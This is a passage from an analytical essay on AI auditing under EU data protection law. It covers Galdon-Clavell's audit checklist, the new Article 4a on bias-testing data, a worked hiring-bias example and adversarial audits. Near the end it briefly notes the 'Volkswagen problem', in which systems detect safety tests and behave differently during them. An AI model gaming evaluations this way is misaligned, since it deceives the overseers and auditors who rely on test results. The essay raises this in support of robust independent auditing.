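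Minimization also protects users in a way that bias testing doesn't, because a company can't leak, sell or misuse a record it never made. An app could pass a bias test while building an intrusive profile of every user. REM!X is therefore a poor argument for collecting everyone's gender by default, but a much better one for collecting it from a sample, for a stated purpose and a limited time.

### What the law now allows

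The GDPR did not forbid Alpha Health from collecting the gender and age of a sample of users. Neither is a special category of data, and neither is on the list of such categories that Eticas included in the audit. The company could probably have justified asking some users for both if it had named bias testing as a purpose. Ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and health are special categories under Article 9, but a trial with volunteers could have relied on explicit consent. Eticas concluded that REM!X ran no risk of collecting special categories, but it discussed only biometric data and sexual orientation. It did not consider whether an app about anxiety that records moods is collecting health data.

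The EU's AI Act of 2024 added another route for processing sensitive data. Article 10(5) let providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, process special categories of personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It applied only to high-risk systems, a legal class that includes many hiring and credit-scoring tools, so it probably would not have covered a wellbeing recommender like REM!X.

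The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) and moved its rules to a new Article 4a with a much wider scope. Article 4a also covers deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For these added groups, the bias must be of a kind likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. All of them must meet six conditions:

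- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the organisation applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality duties, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
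- Its records explain why the sensitive data was strictly necessary.

The wider scope was controversial. In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, two EU data protection bodies asked for the processing to remain strictly necessary and for clear limits on its scope, the National Law Review reports. They also wanted it allowed only where the risk from bias was sufficiently serious, according to a summary published by Mondaq. The final agreement reinstated the "strict necessity" standard, which Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists among the stricter safeguards.

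The regulation became law on 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (AKOS, 2026), a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator. So as of December 2026, Article 4a has replaced Article 10(5). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted that a separate omnibus, which would amend the GDPR itself, was still in the legislative process in July.

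Article 4a would have helped REM!X only a little. It permits testing but does not require it for systems outside the high-risk class, so a company that would rather not know whether its system discriminates can still choose not to collect the data. Eticas had also rated the app's risks as low, which would make it hard to argue that sensitive data was strictly necessary.

The ban on access by other parties could cause more trouble because, read literally, it would stop a company from giving an outside auditor like Eticas the records needed for the audit. The company could run the test itself and share the rates for each group, like the first two rows of the invented table, but then the auditor would have to trust the company's arithmetic and choice of sample.

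## A checklist for auditing AI under data protection law

In January 2023 Galdon-Clavell submitted a checklist for auditing AI to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national data protection authorities coordinate their work. Spain's authority, the AEPD, had started the project, and the Board commissioned her through a programme for outside experts. The project page, *AI Auditing*, gives February 2023 as the completion date. The Board published the document in June 2024, with a notice that its views are hers and not necessarily the Board's. No company has to follow the checklist, but many of its questions concern duties the GDPR already imposes.

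Galdon Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2023) describes an algorithmic audit as an inspection of a system in the setting where it runs, including the data it uses and the people it affects. A model can perform well in the laboratory and still cause harm once people act on its output, so most of her method deals with the data that enters the system and the decisions that result. She wrote the checklist for regulators, developers and buyers, who could use audit reports to compare vendors. Such comparisons might help the public officials whose judgement of technology she had doubted in her work on smart cities.

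### What comes from the Spanish authority

Much of the legal content is older than her project. On 12 January 2021, the AEPD published its own audit requirements for data processing that involves AI, according to *AEPD guidelines* (2021), a notice from EFDPO, a federation of data protection officers. Aphaia's *Spanish DPA AEPD publishes Guidelines on AI audits* describes them as a list of controls from which an auditor chooses those that suit each case.

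Galdon-Clavell's checklist adopts the AEPD's controls with almost the same headings and the same five groups: identification and transparency, purpose, bases, data management, and verification and validation. The AEPD wrote statements for an auditor to confirm, and the checklist turns them into questions, not always smoothly. One begins "Has a sample size analysis has been carried out". The adopted passages also use the term "AI-based component", while the rest of the document mostly uses "AI system".

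The AEPD therefore deserves credit for the questions on proportionality, storage, minimization and bias control. Galdon-Clavell placed them in a larger procedure that starts with a model card and system map and also includes an account of where bias enters, statistical tests, an optional external audit and a public report. The model card was not new either, since developers already used them.

### The checklist applied to a hiring system

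Suppose a retailer buys software that reads CVs and scores applicants for shop jobs. The vendor trained it on the retailer's past hires, and managers interview the highest-scoring applicants.

The auditor starts with the model card, which summarizes the system's purpose, version, suppliers, training data, decision variables and results for protected groups, and explains how people can contest a decision. The auditor also records whether certain documents exist, including a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), data-sharing agreements and ethics approvals. The retailer has to justify any that are missing.

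The system map then separates three things that people often confuse. The model is the trained scoring rule. The system is the whole technology, including the website that collects CVs and the screen that managers see. The process runs from the application to the hiring decision, including what managers do with the score. If managers read only the first page of a ranked list, a small difference in scores can decide who gets an interview, and an auditor who examined only the model would miss this.

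The AEPD's questions begin at this stage. The table adapts some of them to the retailer.

| GDPR duty | Evidence the auditor looks for | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation, Article 5(1)(b) | A documented purpose, and legal grounds for any other use | Do managers also use the score to set pay? |
| Necessity and proportionality, Article 35(7)(b) | A comparison with other options, including better-tested tools that use less data | Did the retailer compare the software with a short form that staff read? |
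| Storage limitation, Article 5(1)(e) | Deadlines for erasing data | When does the retailer delete the CVs of people it rejected? |
| Accuracy, Article 5(1)(d) | Rates of false positives and false negatives | How many rejected applicants could have done the job? |
| Limits on automated decisions, Article 22 | A procedure for human intervention | Can a rejected applicant get a person to look again? |

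Under storage, the auditor must also check whether the organisation has a policy of keeping a sample of its training data for audits, and whether that policy keeps the risk to the people in the sample low. If some information is needed for bias testing but not for training, the organisation should store it separately and remove identifying details. The retailer could then keep applicants' sex out of the scoring software and still give it to the people who test the results.

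That arrangement would have avoided the failed bias test of REM!X. The AEPD published it seven months after Eticas's audit came out, but the timing alone doesn't show that the audit influenced it.

### Where bias enters

The second half of the document deals with bias, which Galdon-Clavell treats as a problem that can arise at any point in a system's life. She lists eight "moments" when it can occur: the steps from the world to data, to a population, to a sample, to variables and their values, to patterns, to predictions, to decisions, and back to the world.

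Historical bias could enter at the first step if the retailer's managers used to prefer men, because the records of past hires would carry that preference into the training data. Automation bias could enter at the seventh step if a manager trusts the score too much. At the last step, records of the people hired become the training data for the next version.

Her list of sources also includes "privacy bias", which she does not define. It could mean the REM!X problem of missing data, but that is a guess.

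An inspector may not have time to examine every moment, so she sets out four core steps: define the protected groups, test the output, examine the training data and calculate fairness metrics. Suppose an independent panel has judged who was qualified, and the retailer's figures look like this.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 600 |
| Interviewed | 60 | 150 |
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 200 |
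| Qualified and interviewed | 50 | 100 |
| Unqualified and interviewed | 10 | 50 |

The software selects 15% of women and 25% of men. The risk difference, one rate minus the other, is 10 percentage points, and the risk ratio, the women's rate divided by the men's, is 0.6. The system fails demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. But it meets equal opportunity, which requires equal rates among qualified people, because half of the qualified applicants in each group got an interview. It fails equalized odds, which also requires equal rates among unqualified people, because it selects about 3% of unqualified women and 12.5% of unqualified men.

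As with REM!X, a small sample could hide the gap. If the retailer had kept only a tenth of these records, in the same proportions, the auditor could not rule out chance as the cause.

Galdon-Clavell does not say which metric should take priority or how large a gap is too large. The auditor should discuss any inconsistency with the developers. That leaves room for judgement, but two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about this retailer and both claim to have followed the checklist.

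Dawson (2026) later interviewed Galdon-Clavell in *From Audit to Insurance* for Armilla, an AI insurer and business partner of Eticas. She said standards should set acceptable ranges, and that a system's results should match the demographics of the people it affects as closely as possible. The retailer does badly on that measure, since women are 40% of applicants but under 29% of those interviewed.

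The benchmark makes sense for hiring, but Galdon-Clavell also applies it to cancer screening, where it needs more care because a disease may be more common in one group than another. For language models in education, Eticas has suggested that fewer than 2% of cases of harm or drift should go unidentified. An auditor could estimate that share only by searching a sample again with a different method, and she does not describe such a method.

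The process ends with an internal report on the problems and the fixes, which the company may keep private, and a public report that describes the system, the method, the improvements and a schedule for follow-up audits. Those audits produce reports of their own. Unlike financial auditors, algorithmic auditors also propose solutions and monitor them. This is practical, but they may later assess their own advice, as Eticas did with REM!X.

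Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who runs an auditing firm, argues that nobody can reduce auditing to a checklist and that an audit can create a false sense of security (Frazier and O'Neil, 2026, *Let's Do the Science! Talking Algorithms with Cathy O'Neill*). This criticism applies to Galdon-Clavell's method less than its title suggests, because she requires interviews with developers and sometimes with the people affected. But many of the AEPD's questions concern whether a procedure or document exists, and a company can produce a document without changing anything.

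### Before use and after it

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and an audit can include the same question about proportionality but serve different purposes. At the DPIA stage, the organisation can still choose another method, but it has to predict the risks. An auditor examines the existing system and can compare those predictions with the results. For example, a retailer might promise in its DPIA that a manager will review every rejection, and an auditor who checks the logs may find that the manager spends four seconds on each.

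An audit that a company commissions also differs from an inspection by a supervisory authority. As Galdon-Clavell notes, the authority may be looking for evidence of an infringement, and its inspection covers only compliance with the GDPR.

She has become impatient with checks before use. In *8M*, an undated Catalunya Europa interview for International Women's Day given after the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, she says the GDPR chose control in advance and produced a theatre of compliance. She says organisations write assessments and create roles, but nobody controls what happens when the system reaches the public. She may be right about many organisations, though she gives no figures, but her description of the law is too harsh. Article 35 of the GDPR also requires a review of the DPIA when the risk changes, and Article 58 lets authorities carry out audits, which is what her own checklist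 is for.

She wants AI to be controlled throughout its life, like a new medicine, which regulators test before it goes on sale and monitor afterwards. The EU is also adding checks by deployers under the AI Act, which Rijo (2026) reports will begin on 2 December 2027, in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. A European Commission method for EU-funded researchers rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels. It doesn't average across rights, so a low risk to privacy can't cancel out a high risk of discrimination.

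The main drawback of auditing a system late is that the option of not building it is gone. Galdon-Clavell admits that an audit "does not prompt a reflection on whether a system should exist". This concession is significant because her earlier method, with Frowd, started from that question.

The proportionality questions partly fill this gap. The auditor must find out whether the organisation compared AI with other options, why it used AI for a new problem, and why it abandoned an earlier method of handling a familiar problem. Galdon-Clavell's list of bias sources also starts with "techno-solutionist bias", which Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* defines as a failure to consider options with little or no technology. A retailer that never considered a short application form would struggle to answer the proportionality questions and would show this bias.

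But the retailer could also write the justification after buying the software. Barcelona could have written one for its cameras without knowing whether they worked, because they had not been evaluated. The effect of the proportionality questions depends largely on who asks them. A consultant can recommend withdrawing the system, and may lose the client by doing so, while a supervisory authority can ban the processing. When an authority asks these questions, it comes fairly close to asking whether the system should exist, although by then the retailer has paid for it and used it to reject people.

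### Auditing without the owner's cooperation

All of this assumes the company gives auditors access to its files. If it refuses, outsiders can still carry out an adversarial audit, which studies a system by what they can observe of it. Galdon-Clavell makes this step optional but highly recommends it for high-risk systems, partly because it can reveal whether the company gave the auditors complete and accurate information.

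Eticas Foundation describes auditing in two phases. In the planning phase, auditors choose a system, study its setting, identify who it affects and check whether they can lawfully get enough information, partly by reading the platform's terms of service. They also form alliances with affected communities. In the second phase, they collect and analyse data and recommend changes. They can scrape public web pages, gather data from volunteers, compare outputs, interview users or run fake profiles with chosen characteristics, known as "sock puppets".

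For the hiring system, auditors could submit pairs of invented applications that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. If the men's versions led to more interviews across many pairs, that would be good evidence of unequal treatment, but it would not show whether the software or a manager caused it. The test also would not show how long the retailer keeps CVs, whether it has a DPIA or what data the vendor used for training, so most of the GDPR questions would remain unanswered.

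Eticas's audit of VioGén, a tool that Spanish police use to assess the risk of further violence against women, was similarly limited because the auditors could not obtain the original database. Instead, they used a public record of homicide victims, which included women killed by partners, and reached survivors through the Ana Bella Foundation. Death records can reveal cases in which protection failed, but they can't show how often the tool was right because they leave out everyone who survived.

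Other systems are easier to observe. Eticas could see what YouTube and TikTok recommended by using them. The method also extends to general-purpose AI. A research group described in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* has audited advertising, retail prices, search engines and social media feeds, and now studies how chatbots discuss social issues.

In the Catalunya Europa interview, Galdon-Clavell says that such reverse engineering can support fairly robust conclusions about whether a system denies benefits because of gender, race or postcode. Her foundation's guide more cautiously presents adversarial audits as a way to find instances of bias rather than to assess the whole system conclusively. The VioGén case fits the guide's description better.

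### Present harms before forecasts

In the headline of a December 2023 *El País* interview, Galdon-Clavell calls artificial intelligence "very poor quality". She had made a similar complaint in September 2021, when La Marea's *Hasta qué punto necesitamos o queremos usar algoritmos para cambiar el mundo* reported her saying that organisations were using very simple algorithms in very complex settings, and that the complexity humans see was science fiction for AI.

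Her complaint is out of date as a verdict on the technology in general. By late 2026 general-purpose models can do long stretches of skilled work, including software engineering and mathematical research. The complaint holds up better for the systems that organisations use to make decisions about people, many of which are not advanced models. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (Magaard, 2026) draws on a decade of audits in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Some systems scored populations that were absent from their training data. Others performed much worse than claimed once auditors accounted for how common the predicted event was. If only 1% of children are at risk, for instance, a model that flags nobody is 99% accurate. Bias also persisted after developers removed protected attributes.

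Magaard counted fewer than twenty published independent audits of deployed systems across these regions in ten years, against hundreds of documented public-sector algorithms. That count supports Galdon-Clavell's main reason for her priorities, which is that almost nobody measures what AI does after release. In March 2026 she told Dawson that this was like designing aircraft without data on whether they fly. Developers need reports of actual harm to know which safeguards to build, and she says that without them much work on safety and regulation is a waste of time and money.

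Her other reason is about incentives. She tells Catalunya Europa that a bank will notice if its software refuses credit to women, because that hurts its business, but that no company has a commercial reason to measure a slow erosion of democracy. She wants audits that make companies account for such effects and public bodies that can do the same work. She also holds companies fully responsible for tools that produce pornographic or defamatory deepfakes, though she acknowledges that preventing every misuse would require unacceptable surveillance.

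Forecasts of catastrophe rank low in this scheme because an auditor needs a hypothesis, a metric and data from real use. Galdon-Clavell tells Dawson that there will always be unknown risks and dynamics nobody can predict, but that she will worry about those once people start dealing effectively with the known ones. She doesn't mention catastrophe there, but it is natural to infer that the remark covers it.

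Some dangers of general-purpose models are known but not visible in ordinary use. A model might be able to help someone attack a power grid long before anyone asks it to. An audit of hiring decisions would never reveal this, and impact data would come only after an attack. Galdon-Clavell's checklist doesn't cover such dangers, since she designed it for systems that make decisions about people from known data sources. The AEPD has begun to address newer systems. Its February 2026 guidance on AI agents, which Mondaq's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective* summarises, applies data minimization through access policies, filtering and pseudonymisation. These measures protect personal data but do not test for dangerous abilities.

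In Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, argues for independent audits of the companies that build the most capable models, examining the whole organisation instead of one model at a time. The Acast notes for the episode mention a "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose engines detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them, and AI safety tests have to withstand the same kind of deception.

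Dawson asked Galdon-Clavell about the comparison with frontier models. She replied that testing a model before release is good and necessary but not sufficient, because risks return when someone retrains, adapts or attacks it, or uses it for something its makers did not intend. This is a good argument against relying on laboratory tests alone, but it does not explain how an impact audit could find a dangerous ability that nobody has yet used. Her comparison with medicine suggests testing for such abilities before release, but she does not say what those tests should measure or what result should stop a launch.
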